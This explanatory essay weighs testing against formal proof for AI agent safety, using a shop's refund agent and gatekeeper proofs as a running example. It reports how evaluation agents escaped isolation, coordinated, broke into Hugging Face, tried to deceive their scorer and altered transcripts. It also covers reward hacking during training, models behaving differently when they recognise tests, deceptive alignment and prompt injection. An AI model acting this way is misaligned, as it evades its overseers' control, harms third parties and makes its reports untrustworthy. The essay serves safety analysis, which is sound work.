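Staged release limits damage that grows with the number of requests, but it does much less about a failure that does all its damage at once. Suppose one request in a million makes an agent do something irreversible. A two-week trial on 2% of the shop's traffic covers 2,800 requests, so it has a 99.7% chance of passing without incident. The agent would then handle all 10,000 requests a day, and the failure would come after about 100 days on average. The trial would probably have delayed the failure without giving any warning of it.

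Evaluators can answer that disasters usually have milder, more common versions that can be measured. Waymo can't yet compare fatal crashes, but it can count crashes in which an airbag went off. Similarly, AI developers test whether a model can carry out single steps of a dangerous task. This answer holds as long as the mild failures have the same causes as the severe ones. If an agent rarely misjudges a broken vase, for example, that is little evidence about whether it would hand over the customer database.

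Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with civil engineering. They write that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, before a deeper theoretical understanding reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

The comparison supports theory, but not formal proof in particular. Bridge engineers calculate the forces, measure the strength of the steel, and add a margin for what they don't know. They also learned part of their theory from collapses. After the Tay Bridge in Scotland fell in a storm in 1879 with a train on it, an inquiry found that the designer had made no special allowance for wind. Better materials and regular inspection presumably explain some of the improvement too. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, because the first is for new bridges and the second seems to be for bridges of all ages.

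Dalrymple and colleagues mention bridges while arguing for quantified safety cases based on evidence, theory or both. They say a rigorous theory of how neural networks generalise might let engineers reason from tested inputs to a wider range. Such a theory would strengthen evaluation, not replace it, but nobody has one for LLMs yet. Bridge engineers could also accept learning from failures, because each collapse destroyed only one bridge.

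### Use that changes the conditions

Once a system is in use, people adapt to it. When customers learn that the agent refunds up to €200 without human review, dishonest ones may start splitting a €600 purchase into three orders. The old requests contain few examples of this, because customers sent them to human staff and had less reason to split orders. Dalrymple and colleagues advise engineers to assume such shifts will happen, since powerful AI is likely to create situations nobody has seen before.

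Proofs have a similar weakness. The better version of the cap limits unapproved refunds to €200 per order. That limit would hold for each of the three orders, so the theorem would remain true, but the customers would have made it less useful.

The AI model may change as well. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers *continual learning*, in which a model's weights keep changing in response to its users. Its example is a coding assistant that refuses risky requests but learns from user satisfaction. Most users who object to a refusal have a legitimate reason, so the assistant learns to give in more and more often. If it passed a test of its refusals before release, the result no longer describes the model six months later. A refund agent that learned this way would probably give refunds more readily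 to anyone who argued.

Developers could continuously test a model that keeps learning, but it would also learn from the tests, and might learn to pass them instead of learning to behave safely. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limiting how far a model may drift before someone has to evaluate it again, logging what it learns, and separating the parts that learn from the parts that keep it safe. It concedes that none of these ideas is fully developed, and thinks large-scale continual learning is still some way off for the most capable models. For now, a developer can avoid the problem by keeping the weights fixed.

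Monitoring is the general reply to changing conditions, but it works much better for common failures than for rare ones. The shop's staff check 6,000 requests a month. If the agent wrongly pays 0.8 of every 1,000 requests, they should find about five wrongful refunds. If the shop investigates whenever they find ten or more, chance alone will trigger an investigation about one month in 40, even if the rate hasn't changed. If the true rate doubles, the shop has about an even chance of noticing in the first month and a three in four chance of noticing within two. But if a failure that affects one request in a million becomes ten times more common, the staff will still find no cases of it in 94% of months.

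### Models that recognise a test

An LLM may also behave differently because it recognises that somebody is testing it. It might notice that the orders in the shop's test database all have the same date, or that the dummy payment tool always returns the same receipt number. Researchers in recent years have generally found that leading LLMs can tell tests from real use better than chance, though not reliably.

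Suppose the refund agent wrongly pays 1% of real requests, but recognises 90% of tests and makes no mistakes on those. The shop would then measure a failure rate of 0.1%, exactly the owner's limit, when the true rate is ten times as high. Running more tests of the same kind would reduce the margin of error around 0.1% without bringing the estimate closer to the true rate.

Dalrymple and colleagues are most concerned about *deceptive alignment*, in which an AI system behaves well during evaluation in order to subvert it. They argue that experiments can't easily rule this out, because any empirical method has to assume that the test inputs resemble the real ones.

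Live use is a good way to expose failures that are common and do little harm. If the agent wrongly paid 1% of real requests, staff would find about 28 wrongful refunds among the 2,800 requests in the two-week trial, instead of the three they expected. The shop can also replay real requests word for word, which gives the agent fewer clues that it is being tested. Neither method would expose a system that behaves well until a rare opportunity arises, because the trial probably wouldn't include one.

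### Revising until the tests pass

Programmers who correct the agent after every failed test gradually fit it to the test. Training can do this automatically. In its technical report on the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI describes an agent in training that had to recreate a program without seeing the original. The agent got access to the original, copied it and received a high score, so the training reinforced the copying. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating became more common during the training that led to the breach.

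The usual precaution against overfitting is a sealed test. The shop could set aside 3,000 requests that its programmers never see and use them once, just before release. If the agent fails and the programmers study the failures, the shop needs a new set, which takes staff 15 days at 200 checks a day. Outside evaluators who keep their questions secret serve the same purpose. These precautions work well against overfitting by people, if those people follow them.

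Proof has an advantage over testing here. Programmers can rewrite a payment function 500 times until they can prove it correct, and the final proof is as good as if the first attempt had succeeded. They can still cheat by weakening the specification, for example by going back to a cap on each payment because it is easier to prove than a cap on each order. But readers can see what the final specification covers, whereas they can't tell from a test score how many failed attempts came before it.

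### The breach of Hugging Face

Several of these problems occurred together in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well AI agents can break into software, using an evaluation of 898 tasks. It had switched off some of the safeguards in its customers' versions so that the results would show what the models could do. The agents ran in isolated environments that were supposed to have no internet access. They got out, found login credentials that other people had accidentally made public, and used them to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of its servers and copied some of its private code.

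METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

Many of these agents had tasks that may have no solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. Within hours, the agents had found a way to get the required answers by cheating. But they expected the automated scorer to check how they had got the answers, so they looked for a way to deceive it. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find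 solutions. OpenAI's scorer had no such check and would have accepted the answers the agents already had, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

The usual concern is that an AI model that recognises a test might look safer than it is. Here the agents knew they were being tested, and their efforts to pass made them more dangerous.

In roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, METR also found small-scale tampering, in which an agent had made it look as if it had run a different command from the one it ran. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it saw changed the logs that its graders and monitors rely on. The two findings may concern different records, but either way, an evaluator can't assume that a capable agent's transcript is accurate.

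### What OpenAI noticed, and when

OpenAI gives this account of the warnings:

| Date in 2026 | What people or monitoring tools noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent use a message board, and saw forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July incident did not know the significance of the messages |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected an agent scanning the internal network | On-call staff traced it to the evaluation but advised that it need not stop |
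| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of an internal service that the agents had overloaded | Staff took the service offline, found that agents had gained control of it, and closed the gaps they knew of. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that somebody had broken into its systems | OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to ask about its own data |
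| 19 July | A monitoring tool detected unusual activity inside OpenAI | Staff stopped the evaluation and linked it to Hugging Face the next day |

People at OpenAI had seen parts of the problem three times before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The operational model requires evidence to lead to decisions, but on 27 June staff had the evidence and let the evaluation continue. A rule written in advance that an agent's attempt to leave its environment always stops the run might have changed that decision, whereas a better detector would not have.

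OpenAI's monitoring did not detect the breach, and the company learned of its agents' part in it only while investigating later activity on its own network. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had tested and validated the isolated environment beforehand, and the agents escaped through flaws nobody knew about. This closely fits the objection about attackers, because the tests had shown that the barriers worked, but not that they would work against hundreds of agents sharing what they found.

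OpenAI also had software that monitors what models write while they reason, but it did not run on these evaluations. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI had used hindsight to make the software better at recognising this behaviour, so the claim is weak evidence about the next incident. The admissions about missed warnings deserve more trust because they are against OpenAI's interest. METR can't settle either point, because its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, concentrated on 7 to 13 July, and did not check the claims in OpenAI's report.

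The harm came from the test. OpenAI later found that agents with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT were over 100 times less likely to attack systems in this way, which suggests that the evaluation was more dangerous than the product. The shop can test its agent safely by giving it a payment tool that moves no money. But a test of how well an agent can hack requires an agent that can hack, so a weakness in the agent's isolation puts other people at risk. In the test's defence, the models had these abilities whether or not anyone measured them, and OpenAI now knows what its agents can do. But Hugging Face bore some of the harm without having been asked.

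### Two pauses in training

After the breach, OpenAI immediately paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code. In August it announced that it had also paused some training for two weeks. Its largest planned runs were still on hold then, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company also introduced a rule for the most severe alerts. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they should pause the activity.

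On 20 September another agent got round a block on internet access, and the alert came after 15 minutes. In July the agents had been on the internet for 11 days before the alert that led OpenAI to them. Detection had become much faster, but the company's barriers had failed again. The September run also went on for hours after the alert, far longer than the new rule allows, if the rule applied to that alert.

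KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that the pause was the company's second in three months. During the 11-day pause, OpenAI let teams of agents attack its own research environment. According to the statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found unknown flaws, escaped from their isolated environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI made repairs and resumed training on 1 October. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out a hidden route that is harder to exploit or that OpenAI did not find.

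The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier that year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. By then, the company had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so Hugging Face was not an isolated case.

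The operational model worked as its supporters describe. Incidents led to pauses, new tests and repairs, but most of the repairs closed gaps that somebody had already found. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* also describes offline training environments. These go further, because an agent without a connection can't exploit flaws in outside systems, even unknown ones.

### Omohundro's stronger claim

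Omohundro argues that a complex system without a proof of its safety properties is very likely to be unsafe, because powerful AI will find and exploit every weakness. This is hard to defend as a description of past software, since hardly any of the large systems that Hoare wrote about had such a proof, yet their errors had killed very few people. But most of those errors were harmless only because nobody was looking for them.

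If a system has 20 weaknesses and attackers have an independent 1% chance of finding each one, there is an 82% chance that they find none. If better AI raises the chance of finding each to 20%, the chance that they find none falls to about 1%, even though the software hasn't changed. OpenAI's agents found unknown flaws in July and again during the September pause, so Omohundro has good evidence that attackers are getting better at finding weaknesses.

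Defenders can use the same AI, though. If they find and fix 18 of the 20 weaknesses first, the better attackers have only a 36% chance of finding one of the remaining two. That is still too high for a power station, but far from certain failure. Some weaknesses need only ordinary maintenance. One of the flaws that OpenAI's agents found was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. The Straits Times reports that the fix had been in Brotli's source code since February, before anyone knew that the error was a security risk, but there had been no new release. Publishing the corrected version would have removed the flaw without a proof.

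Omohundro's claim is therefore strongest for complex systems that capable attackers can reach and where even one successful attack would be unacceptable. It is a reason to distrust such systems when they lack a proof, but it is not evidence that anyone can produce the proof, or that the proof would cover the route an attacker takes.

### Independent layers and models of the attacker

The other main reply to these objections is to use several layers of defence. Layers add little protection if they fail on the same inputs. OpenAI concludes from the breach that every security goal needs overlapping, independent controls.

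In July the layers weren't independent. The evaluation ran without the filters, instructions and automatic reviews that protect OpenAI's products, and without the software that monitors reasoning, all because OpenAI had not extended these protections to all its internal evaluations. Attackers make independence harder to achieve, because they can look for one input that gets through every layer. Wording that misleads the agent may mislead a second LLM too, but not a fraud check that uses only the amounts and the customer's order history.

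Layers outside the AI model also help when the model recognises tests, since a limit on payments works even if the agent behaves differently in real use. Limited exposure helps with changing conditions and with models that recognise tests, as long as failures are common enough to notice and minor enough to tolerate. Sealed tests deal reasonably well with programmers who revise their software until it passes. None of these measures provides good evidence that a capable attacker won't cause a rare and irreversible disaster, so the advocates of proof are right about the limits of testing in that case.

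But a proof would also have needed an accurate description of the attacker. If OpenAI had proved that its network filter blocked every direct connection from the isolated environments to the internet, the proof could have remained valid throughout July, because the agents sent their requests through an internal service that OpenAI had allowed to download software. To rule out the escape, the proof would have had to cover that service too, including flaws that its developers didn't know about. An offline environment has fewer such routes, so engineers would have much less to describe and prove.

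## Proving the software around the model

An agent that pays refunds can't work offline, but its programmers can limit it to one outside connection and prove properties of that connection. They put a gatekeeper program between the AI model and the payment provider to make or refuse each payment the model proposes. Only the gatekeeper has the password for the shop's account, so the model can't move money any other way.

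Omohundro's papers on provable safety focus on this design because programmers then have to prove something only about the gatekeeper, not the LLM.

### A proof of the refund limit

In the simplest version, the LLM writes an order number and an amount, and the gatekeeper follows one rule:

if amount ≤ 200 or an employee has approved the refund, pay it; otherwise, send it to an employee

The gatekeeper has only one instruction that pays money, and it runs that instruction only when the test succeeds. The test succeeds only if the amount is at most €200 or an employee has approved the refund. The gatekeeper therefore never pays more than €200 without approval. This proof doesn't depend on how the LLM chose the amount, so it holds whatever the LLM writes.

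But this rule has the same gap as the first formula for the cap, since the agent could refund €200 on one television again and again. To prevent this, the gatekeeper has to remember what it has paid. Let T be the total it has refunded on an order without approval, starting at 0. When the LLM requests an unapproved refund of a euros, the gatekeeper takes these steps:

1. If a is not greater than 0, refuse.
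2. If T + a ≤ 200, save T + a as the new T, and then pay a.
3. Otherwise, send the request to an employee.

The programmers can prove the new limit by *induction*, which means showing that a claim is true at the start and that no single step can make it false. The claim here is that the unapproved refunds on an order add up to at most *T*, and that *T* is at most 200. Before the first request, both numbers are 0. If the gatekeeper refuses a request or passes it on, neither number changes. If it pays, both grow by the amount *a*, and the new *T* is at most 200 because the gatekeeper checks this before paying. The claim is therefore true after any number of requests. The television's owner gets €200 from the agent, and an employee sees the next request.

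The first step is needed because a refund amount could be negative. A refund of −€200 would lower T by 200, but if the payment provider rejected the negative payment, no money would come back. The LLM could then alternate between refunds of −€200 and €200 forever.

The order of saving and paying matters too. If the gatekeeper pays before saving the new total, a server crash between the two steps could make it pay the same €200 again. If it saves first, a crash may leave a customer without a refund, but staff can correct that.

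The proof also assumes that the gatekeeper finishes one request before starting the next. Two copies running at once could both read a total of 0 and both pay €200, so the shop has to lock each order's record during the check. If customers start splitting purchases into several orders, the shop will also need a limit per customer, with its own total and short proof.

### What the gatekeeper can't check

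Most of the shop's wrongful refunds are below €200, and the proof does nothing about them. A gatekeeper can compare numbers and look up records, which covers part of what the owner wants:

| What the owner wants | What the gatekeeper can check | What tests and staff have to cover |
|---|---|---|
| At most €200 per order without approval | The amount and the running total | Whether the proof's assumptions are true |
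| Money goes back to the buyer | That the refund goes to the card that paid | Whether the buyer's card was stolen |
| Only entitled customers get refunds | That the order exists and the return period hasn't ended | Whether the vase arrived broken |
| The agent's messages are true | That any refund it announces appears in the payment log | Whether it explains the returns policy correctly |
| Entitled customers get their money | That every approved request goes to the provider | Whether the agent wrongly turned someone away |

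The last row needs what computer scientists call a *liveness* property, which requires that something good eventually happens. The limit is a *safety* property, which requires only that something bad never happens, so a gatekeeper that refused every refund would satisfy it. The programmers could prove that the gatekeeper eventually sends every approved refund to the provider, provided that the server keeps running, but they can't prove that the agent recognises every customer who deserves one.

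Advice is harder still. If a customer asks whether a cracked glass kettle is safe to use and the agent says yes, the gatekeeper has no payment to check. The shop could send replies about damaged electrical goods to an employee, but the program that picks out those replies would probably be another LLM.

### Backup controllers and monitors

Refusing an action is a good response only if doing nothing is safe. A refund can wait until morning, but an aircraft needs continuous control. Systems that can't safely stop need a proved backup controller that can take over, a design called a *simplex architecture*. The shop's daily limit of €100,000 worked this way, with the staff queue as the backup.

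In a related design, a simple monitor watches a complex system and raises an alarm, to which a larger system responds. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) analyse this design for aircraft in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* and describe two incidents in which the choice of what to monitor caused trouble.

In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 lost power over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer controlling the fuel transfer gave the right commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. An independent device measured the fuel and could warn of low levels, but the warning computer ignored it unless both fuel-control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby would have monitored how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier in the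 flight.

The other incident, in May 1997, was a false alarm. A monitor on an Airbus A300 treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft was stalling and had rolled that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset, which blanked the instrument displays while the pilots were trying to recover. The monitor had done what its specification required, so proving that it met the specification would not have helped.

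A false alarm from the refund gatekeeper only makes a customer wait for an employee, so its programmers can be cautious. The A340 case is more relevant to the shop. The gatekeeper checks each payment, but comparing total refunds with the goods returned to the warehouse is closer to what the owner cares about, and might reveal a fraud in which every payment is within the limit.

### Outputs that come with a proof

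The refund gatekeeper applies one fixed rule. Omohundro proposes that the AI model submit a proof with each program it writes, which would let a gatekeeper use the same proof checker for very different programs.

Suppose the shop sells discounted bundles that change every week, and customers often return only some of the items. An LLM could write a new program each week to calculate the partial refunds. The owner might specify that the refunds for the parts of a bundle must never exceed what the customer paid. The LLM would submit its program with a proof that it meets this specification, and the shop would install the program only if the checker accepted the proof.

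Relying on a formal proof is practical because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Tegmark, in his talk *Provably Safe AI*, compares a proof to a needle in a haystack, which is hard to find but easy to recognise. He says a proof checker needs only about 300 lines of Python, so people can inspect the checker even when the program and its proof are too long to read.

Tegmark would like to go further and not deploy the most powerful neural networks at all. People would use them to discover algorithms, have them write those algorithms as verified software, and run only the software. He conjectures that the more intelligent a network is, the larger the share of its knowledge people can extract this way. The conjecture may be true, but it is the weakest part of his proposal. People can write down the rules for bundle prices, but nobody has yet extracted a short program that recognises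 a broken vase in a photo.

### CaMeL and the cost of restricting an agent

A gatekeeper that checks only the amount of a refund can't determine why the agent requested it. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads while working for someone else. For example, an employee might ask an assistant to pay the refunds that the warehouse confirmed today, and one customer's email might contain an instruction to add three more.

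*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, describes an agent called CaMeL that is designed to prevent this. One LLM sees only the employee's request and writes a short program. Another LLM extracts facts from the emails but can't call any tools. A special interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks the values against human-written rules before each tool call.

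The shop's rules might require the amount and recipient of a refund to come only from the warehouse list and the order database. An email then couldn't add a customer or change an amount, even if it persuaded the LLM. This protection is built into the agent, so it works without training the LLM to resist tricks, provided the interpreter and the rules are correct.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of tasks in settings such as email, banking and travel booking. An agent using CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, while an unprotected agent completed 84%. If the shop's completion rate fell by as much, staff would have to handle about 700 more of its 10,000 daily requests. Part of the loss is hard to avoid, because some tasks require an agent to read untrusted text before it can know what to do next. For example, CaMeL prevents an assistant from doing whatever an email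 says, even when an employee asks it to.

CaMeL also assumes that the person making the request is honest. This suits the employee's assistant better than the refund agent, whose users include fraudsters. If a customer lies in an email about a broken vase, the LLM that reads it may record the vase as broken. The lie doesn't change the program's steps, so the interpreter would not block it.

### How well AI writes proved code

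At the seL4 team's rate, a specialist might need six or seven weeks to prove a 100-line payment function correct. AI models can now do much of this work. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested nine LLMs on *vericoding*, in which a model receives a formal specification and has to write both the code and a proof that the code meets the specification.

The researchers, who included Tegmark, collected 12,504 specifications in three languages. The sources ranged from programming exercises to the documentation of NumPy, a library for numerical calculations. LLMs translated many of the specifications between languages. Each model had five attempts per task, or ten on a set about arithmetic with very large numbers, and received the proof checker's error messages after each failure. A script rejected attempts to cheat, such as using a command that makes the checker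 skip a proof.

| Language | Tasks that at least one of the nine models solved | Tasks that the best single model solved |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Verus, for programs in Rust | 44% | 30.9% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | 27% | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

People usually quote the higher figures, which no single model achieved. This is less misleading for vericoding than for ordinary tests, because a valid proof is equally good however many failures came before it. The shop could therefore give its specification to all nine models and keep any answer that the checker accepts. Tegmark also quotes a rise from 68% to 96% in one year on the easier task of proving existing Dafny code, but this compares one model's score with a combined score. The best single model a year later reached 89%.

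Dafny and Verus pass routine proof steps to an automatic solver, while Lean usually needs more of the argument spelled out. The tasks also differed between languages, so the percentages aren't a fair comparison of the languages. *AlgoVeri*, a later benchmark, uses the same 77 classic algorithms, with identical specifications, in all three languages. Gemini-3 Flash solved 40.3% of them in Dafny, which suggests that the 82% partly reflects easy tasks.

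Yao (2026) tested newer models on 423 of the original Lean tasks in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, a thesis that Tegmark supervised. At least one of the 2025 models had solved about 31% of these tasks. GPT-5.4 solved 95% when it worked as an agent, with up to 50 model calls per task and a searchable library of proved mathematics. Under the original procedure, and without extended reasoning, newer American models did only about as well as their predecessors. Much of the improvement therefore came from giving the models more time and better tools.

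Code from real projects is harder to verify. Ehrenborg's *Benchmarks for AI-assisted Formal Verification* describes specifications from a widely used cryptography library, where proving a single function can take an expert days. In preliminary tests, GPT-5-mini, a small model, reproduced 17 of 65 Lean proofs. Newer models seem far more capable. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports that agents without special tools for the task solved between 93 and 100 of 100 proof tasks from software projects. The full set has 500 tasks, and the untested ones may be harder. The agent program still makes a large difference, since GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 100 tasks with one program and 70 with another.

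A high percentage of proved properties can also hide a serious gap. *Vero* (2026), which tests whether agents can build whole verified software projects, counts a project as a success only if the agent proves every property. If an agent proved nine of the ten properties required of the shop's gatekeeper, the tenth might be true but hard to prove, or it might be false because the code can break the refund limit.

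### Why the specification becomes the bottleneck

The refund gatekeeper is about the size of the programs in these benchmarks, so an AI model today could probably write it and prove that it meets its specification. But the benchmarks mostly start from a finished specification, and somebody would have to get the gatekeeper's specification right first.

Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Proof*, measured how much a formal specification helps a model repair software. They took 500 real reports of faults in Python software, each with a known repair, and gave each one a formal specification, a corrected program and a proof. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 85% of the faults when working from the ordinary description and 95% with a correct formal specification. When it had to write its own specification and prove its repair against that, it did no better than without one.

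About a quarter of the repairs that passed every test were still wrong for some input. This is good evidence for the advocates' complaint about testing, but the model's own specifications had the same weakness, usually describing only part of the required behaviour. Ma and colleagues report that only 56% of the specifications passed an audit. However, they also report that 51% failed among the resolved faults and 92% among the unresolved ones, which would mean that fewer than half passed overall. Whichever figures are right, a proof based on one of these specifications would often have certified a faulty repair.

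A model can improve its proofs by trial and error, because the checker immediately accepts or rejects each attempt. It gets no such feedback on a specification. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) explains that if a specification is too weak, the verifier may accept a faulty program, and if it is too strong, a correct program may fail. The programmer can't tell from either result that the specification is to blame. The lack of feedback also makes training harder. *AuXSpec* (2026) points out that developers can train a model to write code by rewarding it for passing tests, but that tests don't directly provide such an easily computed reward for specifications in Lean.

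Programmers can still test a specification indirectly. Ma and colleagues make small changes to a correct program, such as replacing one operator, and try to prove the damaged version. If the proof still succeeds, the specification is incomplete. Suppose a programmer deletes the gatekeeper's instruction to save the new total. The damaged program still passes under the original cap on single payments, which shows that the cap doesn't cover repeated refunds. The proof correctly fails under the limit per order.

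This method can find the television problem without anybody thinking of televisions, but only if the program already keeps a total. It can't find a requirement missing from both the program and the specification, such as a limit per customer. Ma and colleagues accept that nobody can guarantee a specification matches what people informally meant. The newsletter *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* uses the term "elicitation problem" for finding out what people want and checking that the specification captures it. It urges funding for an organisation to work on this problem.

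*VeriBench* (2026) concludes that for current AI agents, stating the right theorem is at least as hard as proving it. The severity of this bottleneck depends on the program. The refund limit fits on one line, which the owner can read and consider carefully. A specification for all of the shop's software would run to hundreds of pages, and if an AI model had written it, the owner would have to read them all or trust the model.

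### Would requiring proofs make AI uncompetitive?

Critics also object that a company insisting on proofs will lose to one that doesn't. The commenter who raised this against Omohundro's rule expected it to hold even after a huge effort to improve verification. A competitor's agent could handle requests that nobody can write a specification for, while the careful company's agent would send them to staff.

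Omohundro replies that people don't need AI systems with goals of their own. In his view, an AI that accepts only formal problems and returns solutions with proofs can solve any problem people want solved. He also expects AI to do most of the extra work, so programmers will only have to realise that formal verification matters and ask for it, without learning it themselves.

The benchmark results support Omohundro on how much effort proofs take. In 2024, the forum post *Provably Safe AI* reported that many researchers expected AI to prove theorems as well as people with doctorates within about two years, and progress since then has roughly matched that forecast. But the post also sketched a hopeful scenario in which, during 2025, groups would train a model to generate verified software and software vulnerabilities would rapidly disappear. OpenAI's agents were still finding new vulnerabilities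 in September 2026. A commenter had warned that the main delay would come from changing how people work and replacing old infrastructure, and so far that looks right. Omohundro suspected that the big changes would come only after AI had caused disasters.

His claim that formal problems are enough is less convincing. A customer with a broken vase wants help with a problem that neither she nor the shop can state formally. A competitor whose agent looks at a photo of the vase will serve her faster.

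A law could remove the disadvantage by making every company meet the same requirement, as Tegmark proposes for AGI. However, *Provably Safe AI* argues that a pause in AI development would be unstable because other countries could continue, and the same argument applies to a national law requiring proofs. The post suggests that governments could eventually enforce treaties with chips that run only AI models within agreed constraints. Such chips would themselves need proofs about physical devices, where progress has been slowest.

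The objection is much weaker for a gatekeeper that checks only a few dangerous actions. The refund limit takes the computer almost no time and sends only unusually large refunds to staff. It may make the shop more competitive, because the owner can use a cheaper LLM, or replace one without repeating the proof. Littlewood and Rushby describe a similar arrangement in aviation guidelines, which suggest that a system needing the highest level of assurance can use a main component built to a lower level if its monitor meets the highest level. CaMeL's loss of seven percentage points is a more serious drawback, but a bank might accept it. Requiring a proof for everything an agent does, however, would rule out most of what people want agents for.

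### Multiplying the agent's failure rate by the doubt about the gatekeeper

A team that has both test results and a proof needs a way to combine them. Littlewood worked on this problem for the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The main system ran about 100,000 lines of software. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code was free of errors, so the requirement was that it fail at most once in 1,000 demands. A much simpler backup without software could also shut the reactor down, and engineers might plausibly have claimed that its design had no faults.

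Littlewood and Rushby show how to combine these two kinds of claim. For the shop, let p be the probability that the agent tries to exceed the refund limit on a randomly chosen request. Let q be the probability that the gatekeeper has any flaw that could ever let such a refund through. The shop loses money only if the agent makes the attempt and the gatekeeper fails to stop it. A gatekeeper without flaws always stops it. To be cautious, Littlewood and Rushby assume that a flawed one never does. Then

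P(refund above the limit) ≤ P(attempt and flawed gatekeeper) = p × q

Suppose the agent handles 10,000 requests a day and makes such an attempt on 1 in 1,000, or ten a day. Suppose also that careful reviewers put the chance of a flaw in the gatekeeper at 1 in 100. The probability of a failure on any request is then at most 1 in 100,000, which on average means one failure every ten days instead of ten a day. To support that figure from tests alone, the shop would need about 300,000 clean requests. It needs only about 3,000 to support the 1 in 1,000 figure for the agent, but the proof and its review then have to support the rest.

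Multiplying the failure probabilities of two LLMs that check each other would be wrong, because both are more likely to fail on the same hard requests. But a gatekeeper program either has a flaw or doesn't, whatever the request, and knowing that it has one doesn't help predict whether the agent will misbehave on the next request.

The average of one failure in ten days combines a 99% chance that the gatekeeper has no flaw and no such refund ever gets through with a 1% chance that it has a flaw and up to ten get through every day. If a flawed gatekeeper let every attempt through, staff who compared the payment log with the limit would notice on the first day. The dangerous flaws are those that take effect only rarely, and the bound is too pessimistic for them.

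The calculation also applies only to failures that the gatekeeper is meant to stop. It doesn't cover the ten wrongful refunds a day that the owner tolerates, because each is within the limit and even a flawless gatekeeper would allow it.

#### What the calculation assumes

Littlewood and Rushby choose to call the gatekeeper "perfect" rather than "proved". A perfect gatekeeper never allows the harm that the owner wants to prevent, whereas a proved one meets its specification, which may be wrong. The original cap on single payments had a valid proof, but it was certainly an imperfect way to limit losses on each order. The 1 in 100 chance that the gatekeeper is imperfect must include doubts about the specification, the checker and the hardware. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible for simple, thoroughly analysed software, but they admit that nobody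 had experience estimating this probability.

The agent and the gatekeeper may also share a source of error. If both use the same table of exchange rates, one wrong entry could make the agent request too much and make the gatekeeper allow it. Littlewood and Rushby add a term C for such common causes, so the bound becomes approximately

C + p × q

They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value for C. With the shop's numbers, this doubles the total to about 2 in 100,000, or one failure every five days. Even if the gatekeeper were a hundred times more trustworthy, C would still allow one failure every ten days. The shop would do better to give the gatekeeper its own exchange rates.

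The reviewers' opinions can be linked as well. If they see the agent fail in a surprising way, they may wonder whether anybody understood the requirements, and trust the gatekeeper less. Littlewood and Rushby also use C to account for this. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, returns to the problem that an assessor's beliefs about the two parts are unlikely to be independent. Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo developed another method, which multiplies the claimed figures and adds the doubts about them. An assessor who is 95% sure of the figure for the agent and 90% sure of the figure for the gatekeeper can be at least 85% sure of their product.

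The most important assumption for the refund agent is that requests arrive at random, and a fraudster breaks it by choosing his requests. If he finds a message that always makes the agent ask for too much, p rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1, and the tests on ordinary requests no longer reduce the bound. If he also knows of a flaw in the gatekeeper, he can write requests that exploit it, so the agent's failures and the gatekeeper's flaw are no longer unrelated.

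A perfect gatekeeper would still stop the fraudster, so the owner's protection now depends entirely on q, the probability that the gatekeeper is imperfect. If q is 1 in 100, the owner has a 99% chance of losing no more than the limit and a 1% chance of losing as much as the fraudster chooses to take before somebody notices. The true q may be higher, because reviewers who estimated it by looking for programming errors may not have considered a fraudster who gets around the gatekeeper by stealing an employee's password.
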